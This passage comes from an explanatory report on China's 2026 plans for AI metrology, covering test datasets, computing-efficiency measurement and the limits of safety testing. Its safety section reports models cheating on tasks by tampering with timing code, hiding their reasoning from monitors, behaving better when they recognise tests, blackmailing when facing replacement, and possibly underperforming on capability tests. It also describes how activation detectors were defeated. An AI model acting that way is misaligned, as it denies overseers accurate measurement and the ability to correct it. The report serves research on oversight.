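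This protects the answers better than the questions. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every question and have its own doctors label the images. Running the model on the centre's computers would prevent this, but some companies won't hand over their models. A developer could also submit 20 equally good versions and advertise the best score. On a test with 1,000 questions, this could add about 2 points by luck, if the versions' errors are independent. Limiting submissions would reduce this advantage.

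Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad labels. An institute could let a second institute inspect the dataset, much as national laboratories compare their weights, or it could publish the questions once it retires them.

Refreshing a test means replacing its questions regularly. The Beijing centre draws partly on textbooks and medical guidelines that their publishers keep updating. Replacing questions makes old and new scores hard to compare. To connect them, an institute could keep a model whose training ended before either set of questions was written, and run it on both. If that model scores 85% on the old set and 82% on the new one, the new set is about 3 points harder, and another model that scores 84% on the new set would have scored about 87% on the old. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 3-point estimate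 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the comparison is fairly imprecise.

In some subjects, generating test questions by computer avoids both leakage and the need for labelling. A computer can produce a new arithmetic problem for each test and calculate the answer exactly. An artificial tumour also has a known size and position, but a program that finds it may still miss real tumours that look different. The Japanese guidebook warns that unsuitable synthetic data can lead to inaccurate results and says it should be clear how developers produce the data.

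For diagnosis, the best choice seems to be a secret set of real scans that are regularly replaced, supplemented with generated images for rare cases. Tests of mathematics and programming could rely much more on generated questions. None of these methods would let SAMR use the same files as both open training data and a lasting measurement standard.

### The committee for standard reference data

News that SAMR had approved a national technical committee for standard reference data became public on 16 June 2026, less than three weeks after news of the guidelines. CCTV News's *全国标准参考数据计量技术委员会获批成立* (2026) gives the committee's code as MTC48 and calls such data the "standard weights" (标准砝码) of the data world. The data are meant to help people judge whether other data are accurate, whether results are credible and whether others can reproduce a method.

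The committee will work on problems common to all standard reference data and coordinate work on a first batch that is urgently needed. It lists AI first among its priority fields, ahead of quantum technology, advanced materials, health, low-carbon development and advanced manufacturing. Its remit covers both meanings of "standard reference data", from the properties of a material to data for health care. The remit also includes providing a trusted basis for training AI models, so the committee will also face the conflict between training and testing.

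CCTV News reports that in some key fields China lacks enough high-quality data, its technical system is incomplete, and it depends too much on others for supply. The report describes the gap with developed countries as "fairly large" (较大差距). It doesn't mention the guidelines, give a number of datasets or set a deadline.

In medicine, the committee can build on earlier work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed rules for a standard database of retinal photographs in *糖尿病视网膜病变眼底彩照人工智能研究标准数据库的建立规范*. The drug regulator issued written standards for medical AI in 2022. *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析* explains the one that sets general requirements for the documentation, quality and evaluation of datasets. Another covers labelling, which determines how accurate the reference answers are, according to Hao, Wang and Li (2023) in *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第3部分: 数据标注通用要求》解析*. Hao, Wang and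 Li also worked on the retinopathy test set.

In 2024 the regulator issued YY/T 1949-2024, a standard for datasets of retinopathy photographs. It is China's first quality standard for medical AI datasets on a particular disease, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械数据集专用要求: 糖尿病视网膜病变眼底彩照》解析*. Beijing's drug regulator has also drafted instructions for factory inspectors, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南（征求意见稿）*. Under the draft, a company must use different people to label data, review the labels and settle disputes, and must keep records of their training and consistency.

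An institute that follows these documents still has to estimate the label error for each class, link that estimate to a specific version of the dataset, and compare its labels with a more reliable reference. MTC48 could turn these steps into a metrological technical specification. Retinopathy would be a practical place to start because the photographs, trained labellers and several programs to test already exist.

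## How is the efficiency of AI computing measured?

Computing efficiency is the part of the plan closest to ordinary metrology, because the units already exist. A laboratory can measure time in seconds and energy in joules, and it can count completed operations. Inspectors can check a data centre's electricity meter against a calibrated reference meter, much as they check a shop scale with a known weight. The remaining task is to agree on what to count and where to put the meter, and those choices can affect the result far more than instrument errors do.

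### From peak performance to energy per task

AI developers train large models on a *cluster*, a group of linked chips that work on one job. Its *peak performance* is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, it could carry out each second if every arithmetic unit were always busy. *Throughput* is the work it actually completes each second. For language models, work is usually measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Utilisation* is the share of peak performance that goes into useful operations, and *energy per task* is the electricity used divided by the work done.

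Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each parameter takes about six operations per token: two to process the token, and four to work out how the parameters should change. That makes 6 × 70 billion, or 420 billion operations per token. If the cluster has a peak of 10¹⁸ operations a second and processes a million tokens a second, then

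utilisation = (420 × 10⁹ × 10⁶) / 10¹⁸ = 0.42, or 42%

For the rest of the time the arithmetic units are mostly waiting, for example for data from memory or from other chips.

Only one of the three numbers in this calculation is a measurement. The tester counts the tokens, but takes the operations per token from a formula and the peak from the supplier's data sheet. Other reasonable choices give different answers for the same cluster:

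| What the tester does | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Uses the calculation above | 42% |
| Divides by the peak for a shorter number format | 21% |
| Adds the operations that compare tokens with one another | 45% |
| Adds calculations that the chips do twice | 56% |
| Averages over a month in which breakdowns cost 10% of the time | 38% |

The second row concerns how many bits the chips use to store each number. Many chips can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a supplier may advertise the 8-bit peak. Measuring a 16-bit job against that peak halves its calculated utilisation. If the developer switches the job itself to 8 bits and throughput rises by 50%, to 1.5 million tokens a second, utilisation still falls from the original 42% to about 32%.

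The 45% includes *attention*, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In a common design of this size, attention adds about 30 billion operations per token when the training texts are 8,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, it adds about 500 billion, more than all the other operations combined. The 56% includes repeated work, because the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This repetition keeps the chips busier but doesn't improve the model.

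The choice of model also affects the calculation, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters but uses 10 billion at a time, training takes about 60 billion operations per token. At two million tokens a second, the cluster's utilisation is 12%. A tester who mistakenly counted all 70 billion parameters would report 84%.

### Where to put the power meter

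Suppose the chips in the example draw 0.7 megawatts, the complete servers and network draw 1.0, and the whole building, including its cooling, draws 1.3. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so at a million tokens per second, the energy per token is 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3 joules, depending on which equipment is counted.

| What the meter covers | Energy per token | Electricity to train on 15 trillion tokens |
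|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.7 J | 2.9 million kWh |
| Servers and network | 1.0 J | 4.2 million kWh |
| Whole building | 1.3 J | 5.4 million kWh |

If the meter has an uncertainty of 0.5% and repeated runs vary by 2%, the combined uncertainty is about 2.1%. Moving the meter from the chips to the building raises the result by 86%. A laboratory would therefore produce a more useful figure by stating the measurement boundary than by using a more accurate meter.

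Data-centre operators already use a standard ratio called *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Here it is 1.3. A related ratio, *carbon usage effectiveness* (CUE), divides the building's carbon emissions by the same equipment energy. An arm of China Southern Power Grid, one of the country's two main grid companies, and Guangdong Telecom launched a metering system in August that calculates both, according to Sxcoal's *China Southern Power Grid, Guangdong Telecom launch data center power-carbon metering project* (2026). Neither ratio depends on how much useful work the servers do, so a data centre could have an excellent PUE even if its servers did nothing useful.

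Energy per token is harder to determine during *inference*, the stage when a model is in use. A server that answers one user at 50 tokens a second while drawing 5 kW uses 100 J per token. If it answers 64 users at once, it might give each of them 30 tokens a second and draw 8 kW, producing 1,920 tokens a second at about 4 J each. The energy per token falls by a factor of 24, but each user gets a slower answer. A fair test therefore has to set a minimum speed for each user.

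Utilisation is a poor guide here. For each token, inference with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. If the server has eight chips of the same kind as the cluster's, its utilisation with 64 users is only about 3%, because the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory.

### The November document on computing clusters

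The guidance document that SAMR approved in November, 《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》, covers both training and inference. Yicai, citing CCTV News, describes it as the first to set up a system of indicators and a uniform test method for clusters that train and run large models. The announcement doesn't list the indicators. The title uses 效能 (xiàonéng), roughly "effectiveness", which is broader than 能效 (néngxiào), "energy efficiency". The indicators could therefore include throughput, utilisation and reliability, and they may not include energy.

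"First" presumably means first in China and for large models. The International Telecommunication Union (2022), a UN agency, had already recommended a framework, metrics and testing guidance for AI clusters. A Chinese association standard on clusters with optical links, *基于光互连的智能算力集群测试方法* (2025), was also in draft. Its table of contents has separate entries for the test model, its parameters, the dataset and the test environment, which gives a fair idea of what a test method has to specify.

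The November text is a guiding technical document, so it doesn't require suppliers to test anything. SAMR often uses this category for technology that is still changing. In September it approved five such documents from the same working group, covering brain-inspired and optical computing, where engineers are still exploring several technical routes, as CCTV News reported in *5项新标准发布 我国未来计算标准化布局取得重要进展* (2026). Guidance also makes sense for clusters, since a method based on today's number formats and model designs could soon need revision.

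However, suppliers can choose another test. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, started work on AISHPerf, its own benchmark for training and inference, according to a headline in the Securities Times. If the two methods use different models or power boundaries, a supplier can quote whichever result looks better.

### Measuring electricity, computing and carbon together

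One of the ten metrology projects that SAMR and MIIT selected in November is to measure electricity, computing power and carbon emissions together (电力—算力—碳排放协同计量). MIIT's notice, *两部门联合发布计量支撑产业新质生产力发展2026年度重点项目* (2026), groups it with projects that build measurement capacity for future industries. The announcement doesn't name the project's leader or describe its deliverables.

Other projects are described more specifically. The hydrogen project is to produce 13 written standards and metrological technical specifications and six sets of new equipment, according to Chen (2026), *10个“卡脖子”计量项目立项，117项产业计量成果入库*. Chen also reports that metrology institutes and large state companies are working together on most of the ten projects, so a grid or telecoms company may well be involved in the computing project. SAMR and MIIT have told every project team to draw up a detailed plan with interim targets,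 according to ifeng Finance's *十大计量重点攻关项目发布* (2026), so the computing project should eventually have at least a list of deliverables.

The technical problem is that grid companies meter electricity by the building, while customers buy computing by the task or the token. Zhang Zihao, who runs a research centre on the subject at Southern Power Grid's digital arm, told Yicai that the two systems of measurement are very different, and that a task's electricity use and carbon emissions depend on the type of chip and how heavily it is loaded (*电碳算协同从概念走向交易*, 2026).

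State Grid's Zhejiang company has tried to connect the two. In *打开智算“两个黑匣子” 国网浙江电力实现Token级耗电实测与碳足迹核算*, the company's own account of its work, Xu, Zhao and Mao (2026) write that most computing centres know only their total electricity bill and the power drawn by whole machines. The company's method divides a task's consumption among servers and chips, then calculates the energy used for each token. Some of that division depends on convention. If a server draws 3 kW when idle and 8 kW when busy, someone has to decide which tasks to assign the 3 kW to.

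Carbon emissions per token also depend on the choice of emission factor for electricity. China's environment ministry publishes annual average factors, which don't reflect hourly changes in wind and solar power. A drafting note for a proposed Shandong specification, *分时分区电力碳排放因子计量技术规范* (2025), gives this as the reason for calculating factors by hour and by area. The provincial metrology institute is helping to write the specification. The cluster in the example uses 0.36 kWh per million tokens for the whole building. If the grid emits 0.6 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh on a still night and 0.2 kg on a windy afternoon, a million tokens cause 0.22 kg of emissions at night and 0.07 kg in the afternoon, whereas an annual average factor would give the same figure for both.

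The carbon attributed to a kilowatt-hour of electricity depends on which emissions are counted. Accounts for generation, transmission and equipment overlap, so analysts can count some emissions twice and miss others, according to Science and Technology Daily's *覆盖电力系统全链条的测算体系与系统平台建成* (2026). To prevent this, the China Electric Power Research Institute has built a system that adds up emissions from individual pieces of equipment and construction works, and has used it to calculate emission factors for Sichuan and Anhui.

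In a trial in May, State Grid Zhejiang moved some tasks from Jiaxing, near Shanghai, to a data centre in Qinghai during Zhejiang's peak hours. Xu and colleagues report that carbon emissions per token fell by 62%. Running tasks in Zhejiang when solar output was high cut emissions by 36%. These savings came from cleaner electricity and did not require more efficient chips. The account gives no uncertainty for either figure.

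The company's method is also used on TeleAgent, a China Telecom product, where it covers more than 200 billion tokens a day for a little over 30,000 users. That is more than six million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read, so the total probably includes text that software agents process repeatedly while they work. The carbon figure per token would be much higher if the company counted only the tokens in the answers.

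Two documents in preparation could settle some of these conventions. In September the national standardisation administration approved work on a recommended national standard for an indicator that links a data centre's computing output to its carbon emissions. China Mobile, one of the lead drafters, had tried the indicator on more than 20,000 servers, according to the National Business Daily. Beijing's market regulator has drafted *碳计量功能电能表技术规范*, a metrological technical specification for electricity meters that also measure carbon. The carbon meter fits the guidelines more closely because a laboratory can check it.

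### What buyers and planners could do with comparable figures

A buyer mostly needs to know how long a job will take and what it will cost. Suppose a second cluster has a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a utilisation of 32% and a building that draws 1.6 megawatts. It would train the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.14 million tokens a second, 14% faster than the first cluster, but use 1.4 J per token instead of 1.3. A buyer who compared only utilisation would choose the slower cluster, while one with these figures could weigh the extra speed against the price and the electricity bill.

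Exporters may also want carbon figures for their products. In October a platform opened in Yangzhou that uses electricity prices and hourly carbon data to help companies schedule flexible computing jobs. Science and Technology Daily reports in *全国首个城市级算电协同平台投运* (2026) that a maker of power semiconductors there already includes the computing used for chip design in its carbon accounts. The platform also issues certificates of carbon traceability (溯源), though "traceability" here seems to mean identifying where the emissions came from rather than a chain of calibrations.

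China's computing centres used 170 billion kWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption, according to Xinhua's *算电协同（上）* (2026). The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion kWh by 2030, or about 6% of national consumption, the China Youth Daily reports. At that level, a 10% cut in energy per task would save 80 billion kWh a year if demand stayed the same, although cheaper computing would probably increase demand.

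Comparable figures could also show when better software would be a good substitute for new buildings. China had 1,882 × 10¹⁸ operations a second of AI computing capacity at the end of March, according to the Economic Daily's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026). Such totals normally add up peak performance. Raising average utilisation from 30% to 40% would yield as much extra work as adding a third more chips and running them all at 30%.

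The same article describes idle capacity in some places alongside shortages, and a trial national platform that displays the load and utilisation (利用率) of computing centres. Planners would need to know which measure of utilisation it shows. A centre that has rented out 90% of its chips may report 90% utilisation, but if its customers' jobs reach 42% of peak performance, the centre delivers only 38% of its hardware's peak performance.

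### How suppliers could tune a cluster to the test

If contracts or subsidies depended on a test, suppliers would prepare for it, and some of that preparation would be useful. For example, an engineer who sped up communication between chips to get a better score would also make the cluster faster for customers.

Other improvements would disappear after the test. A supplier could write software that is fast only for the published test model, pick its best chips, run the test on a cold day, or finish before the chips get hot enough to slow down. It could also switch to a shorter number format that makes training faster but less accurate. If throughput rises by 50% but the model then needs 10% more tokens to reach the same quality, the real gain is 36%. If the model never reaches that quality, the extra speed may be worthless.

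A test method can block most of these tricks. For training, it can measure the time and energy needed to reach a set level of accuracy, so that imprecise arithmetic brings no advantage. For inference, it can require both a minimum speed for each user and a minimum quality of answers. Testers can also run the cluster for several days, meter the whole building's electricity use, allow only software that customers can get, and include a model the supplier hasn't seen. But a multi-day test on thousands of chips is expensive, because the supplier can't rent them out during it. It would be cheaper to give every cluster a short standard test, then make unannounced checks on a few of them while they do ordinary work for customers.

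## Would such measurements show that an AI system is safe?

Such measurements could show only part of an AI system's safety. A laboratory can measure how often a system fails in a particular test, and a low failure rate is some evidence that it will work well in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about serious failures, which may be too rare to turn up in a test. Developers can also train a system to pass, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. SAMR's summary of the guidelines is mostly about product quality, while other Chinese documents deal with weapons and the loss of human control.

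SAMR promises measurement standards for AI that is 可靠、安全、可信, which Tang translates as "reliable, secure and credible". 安全 (ānquán) means both security against attackers and safety from harm in general, so it is broader than "secure". SAMR's summary doesn't define any of the three words. The Economic Information Daily reports the promise in the same sentence as a plan for research on monitoring and characterising the internal states of AI systems (AI系统内部状态监测与表征).

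### What can researchers read inside a model?

The Economic Daily compares this research to fitting AI with a dashboard (仪表盘). A car's dashboard shows quantities that engineers understand, such as speed and engine temperature. Some of the research may involve similar quantities, because 状态监测 is also the Chinese term for condition monitoring, in which engineers track a turbine's heat and vibration to catch faults early. But SAMR presents the research as a remedy for opaque algorithms, so it probably also intends the research to cover the calculations inside a model.

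Those calculations produce *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. A large model computes thousands of them per layer for every token. Anyone who runs the model can record them exactly, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a formula that researchers fit to the activations. Suppose they collect 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, and record the activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for each. They then look for weights that make the sum

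score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The probe flags any new answer whose score is above a chosen threshold. In early 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in the test sets. Apollo's researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

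Deception is also likely to be rare, so false alarms could far outnumber correct ones, as they can in screening for a rare disease. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer it detected.

A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. To discover what a model has learned by itself, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few *features* from a very long list. Each feature is a pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable idea. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model claimed to be the bridge. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a later model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas led to the answer "Austin",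 and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the features influence what the model does.

The method is still far from providing a reliable readout of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's researchers said their tracing technique gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that features were worse than simple probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and scaled back that line of work.

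A result from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, would especially worry metrologists. Its researchers repeatedly trained the same feature-finding network on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers. For one large network, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Two laboratories that "measured" the features of one model could therefore submit quite different lists without either making a mistake.

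Calibration is difficult too. To check a deception probe, researchers need cases in which they know the model is deceiving someone. The closest equivalent to the inspector's weight is a model with a planted fault. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's files and training data found the goal, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. However, planted faults may not resemble those that arise by accident, so a probe that passes this check could still miss deception that nobody planted.

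### What can 3,000 trials without a failure show?

Counting failures doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of a model. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 independent trials of an AI system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A laboratory that sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can't support a much stronger claim. In general, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

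If people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Failures a day this still allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 1 |

Collecting three million short answers from a chatbot is practical if a computer can mark them, but three million hour-long trials of an agent would take about four months with 1,000 copies running at once. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, from 3,000 to about 4,700.

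The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials are 300 situations repeated ten times each, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation, the laboratory has effectively run only 300 trials, and the limit is then 1 in 100.

Attackers violate the second assumption because they keep trying requests until one works, rather than picking them at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets a model to explain how to make a poison. A laboratory that tried 3,000 wordings would probably not find one that works, while an attacker who automated 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of finding one. For misuse, it is better to measure how much time and skill an attacker needs.

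A *backdoor*, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, is even harder to find by random trials. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needs routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails.

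Statisticians can sometimes predict results for more trials than they have run. Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, and in 2025 Anthropic and outside researchers applied similar mathematics to language models. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't yet done so, and tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. Forecasts based on this trend worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The method still depends on future requests coming from the same source as the test requests.

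The other way to get more trials is to keep counting after launch. A system used a million times a day reaches three million uses in three days. Liu Zhiyuan (2026), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, recommends this in *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系*. He wants testers to evaluate the whole system, including its data, tools and human reviewers, and to continue through purchase, acceptance and operation. For high-risk uses, he would also require controlled trials before a system enters use. His plan would suit a tax assistant, whose mistakes someone can find and correct, but it is less useful where even one failure would be unacceptable.

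### What if the system responds to the test?

Unlike the weight of an apple, an AI system's behavior can change when it is being tested, and its developer can train it to score higher on the test.

Suppose a laboratory measures safety by the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A developer who wants a better score can train the model on similar requests. The model may learn to refuse anything that contains the word "poison", including a question from a worried parent, and still answer dangerous requests that are worded differently. Its score could rise from 90% to 99% with almost no gain in public safety.

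Models can find shortcuts that their developers never intended. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. OpenAI found a related problem when it monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor was useful at first, but when researchers penalised the model during training for reasoning that showed these signs, the model often kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

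The same could happen to instruments that read internal states. In experiments from late 2024, researchers searched for inputs that made a model's activations look harmless. They could often reduce a detector's success rate from 100% to zero while the model still complied with about 90% of the harmful requests. If SAMR certified a probe and developers trained their models to pass it, the models might pass without being any safer.

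In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The instruments were accurate and the laboratories followed the rules, but the results were little guide to emissions on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to distinguish a test from real use during training without anyone intending it.

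Evidence from 2025 shows that AI models' ability to recognise tests already affects results. Researchers gave several leading models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and the best could tell them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people. In another study, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, which reduced them from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

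The effect on a measurement could be large. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 3,000 trials the laboratory would see about three failures instead of 30 and would report a rate of 0.1%. More trials would reduce the uncertainty around 0.1% without bringing the figure closer to 1%. Correcting the figure would require a known rate of misbehaviour, equivalent to the known weight that let the inspector correct a scale that read 4 g high, but nobody has one.

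In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat deception as a basic difficulty for AI safety. They argue that training with human feedback ensures only surface compliance, and that people can't tell from outside whether a model is really following the rules. They also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when it faced replacement, so models don't always behave well under test. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, although a model that treats a test scenario as fiction may behave worse than it would in a real situation.

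Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using recorded requests from real customers and by checking systems in service without warning. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News about an arrangement in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. The spot checks would help most if regulators sampled from live use, as road tests now do for car exhaust.

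### Do the guidelines cover weapons and loss of control?

SAMR's summary mentions neither. The fields and the one parameter it names concern product quality, and the "sense of security" (安全感) that SAMR promises the public suggests products that work as advertised. Research on internal states could one day help detect a deceptive model, but SAMR presents it as a way to explain decisions.

Another part of the government is mainly responsible for severe risks. In September 2025 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published by Geopolitechs, calls the 2024 version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures for different stages of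 a system's life.

The second version covers nearly 30 risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). It warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. It also recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the move from merely preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control a "major leap".

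TC260 published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped to write it, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration's social media account, 网信中国. The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The framework has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents, and it also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

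None of this binds companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use the third version as a ruler (尺子) to measure a company. In metrology terms, the third version is closer to a written standard than to a measurement standard.

A third group of documents contains actual tests of severe risks. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It is easy to confuse with TC260's framework, which also has a version 2.0.

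| Document | Issuer | Severe risks | What it offers for measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guidelines | SAMR and NDRC | None in SAMR's summary | Plans for reference datasets, devices and methods |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | Weapons knowledge and loss of control | A call for a safety assessment system, and a scheme for grading risks |
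| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control | Red and yellow lines for judging test results |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the laboratory's framework to leading models. It covers seven kinds of risk and reports that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. That finding soon became outdated. Yao and colleagues report that by May 2026 an Anthropic model had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in a month of closed testing. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds 17 harder scenarios for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces another set of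 tests for frontier risks, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

These tests measure what a model can do. Developers usually want high scores, but a low score on a hacking test is reassuring, so they have little reason to help the model do its best, and the model itself might perform below its ability. Using few scenarios also leaves the results uncertain. A model that failed in all 17 scenarios could, at 95% confidence, still succeed in up to 16% of similar ones.

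Loss of control is harder to test because nobody has agreed on what to measure. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary describes two aspects: a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A laboratory could measure some of the second quite precisely, such as the time between pressing a stop button and the system's last action. But a short stopping time for a system that doesn't resist being stopped is poor evidence that people could stop one that does.

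Even a perfect measurement of a model would cover only part of the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk from where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can cope. Only the third is a property of the model that a metrology institute could test. If a city improves its screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the same model becomes less dangerous there, though its score on a biology test hasn't changed.

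Tse and colleagues, who work for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, discuss *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Users can remove the safeguards deliberately, or weaken them by accident when they train the model further on harmless data. A certificate for the original files would then be weak evidence that the altered copy is safe, just as a verification sticker is weak evidence that a scale is accurate if someone has since opened it. Developers also can't recall a model they have released. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower warning levels for these models before release.

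### A foundation for safety, or false assurance?

Supporters of AI metrology can point out that safety testers need much of what the guidelines promise. Suppose an evaluator sets a yellow line at 50% on a test of 200 hacking tasks, and a model solves 45%. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such tasks could be above the line. Metrologists have a rule for accepting an item only if its result plus the uncertainty is within the limit. Under that rule, the model would count as crossing the yellow line, but without a stated uncertainty, the evaluator might have reported it as safe.

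Comparable results would also make it harder for a developer to pick the laboratory that gives it the best scores. Sheehan and Singer called the science of measuring AI immature in China and elsewhere, and judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's. Trained testers, secret datasets and shared procedures would be as useful for testing guardrails as for testing tumour detectors. Many harmful failures are also ordinary. If measurement reduced a diagnostic program's missed tumours from 10% to 5%, patients would benefit even if no one had solved the problem of deceptive models.

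People may assume a certificate covers more than the laboratory measured. A hospital manager who sees a national institute's seal beside the words "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信) is unlikely to ask how many trials the institute ran. The Economic Daily already looks forward to a time when every AI decision has a traceable basis and every service has passed strict checks. It expects metrology to help secure the "safety baseline" (安全底线). Wen expects companies that follow TC260's framework to win more trust from consumers. If trust rises faster than safety, buyers may remove the human checks that used to catch mistakes.

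Measurement could also draw developers' attention away from failures that are hard to measure. Institutes will find it easiest to measure properties with clear units and plenty of cases, such as response times and error rates, and managers tend to work on the numbers they have to report. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore spend it on raising a certified score from 98% to 99% instead of fixing a rare but disastrous failure that no certificate covers.

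The first argument is stronger for ordinary products. The second is stronger for the most capable models, where rare failures, attackers and the ability to recognise tests matter most. In both cases, the wording of certificates would matter considerably. A certificate could say "No failures in 3,000 trials of version 2.1 on requests from hospital staff, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000", a claim that a metrology institute could defend and a buyer could use. An institute that certified the same system as "trustworthy" would be vouching for its resistance to attacks the institute hadn't simulated and for its behaviour outside tests, which the institute hadn't observed.

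## Who will do the measuring, and what has been built since May 2026?

Existing metrology institutes, specialist committees and testing companies would do most of the measuring. The main new bodies in the plan are the AI metrology centres that SAMR has promised. By early December 2026, about six months after the guidelines came out, China had a new committee for reference data and a new test method for computing clusters. A limited search of official websites and Chinese news found no approved AI metrology centre and no pilot in healthcare.

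### Institutes and committees

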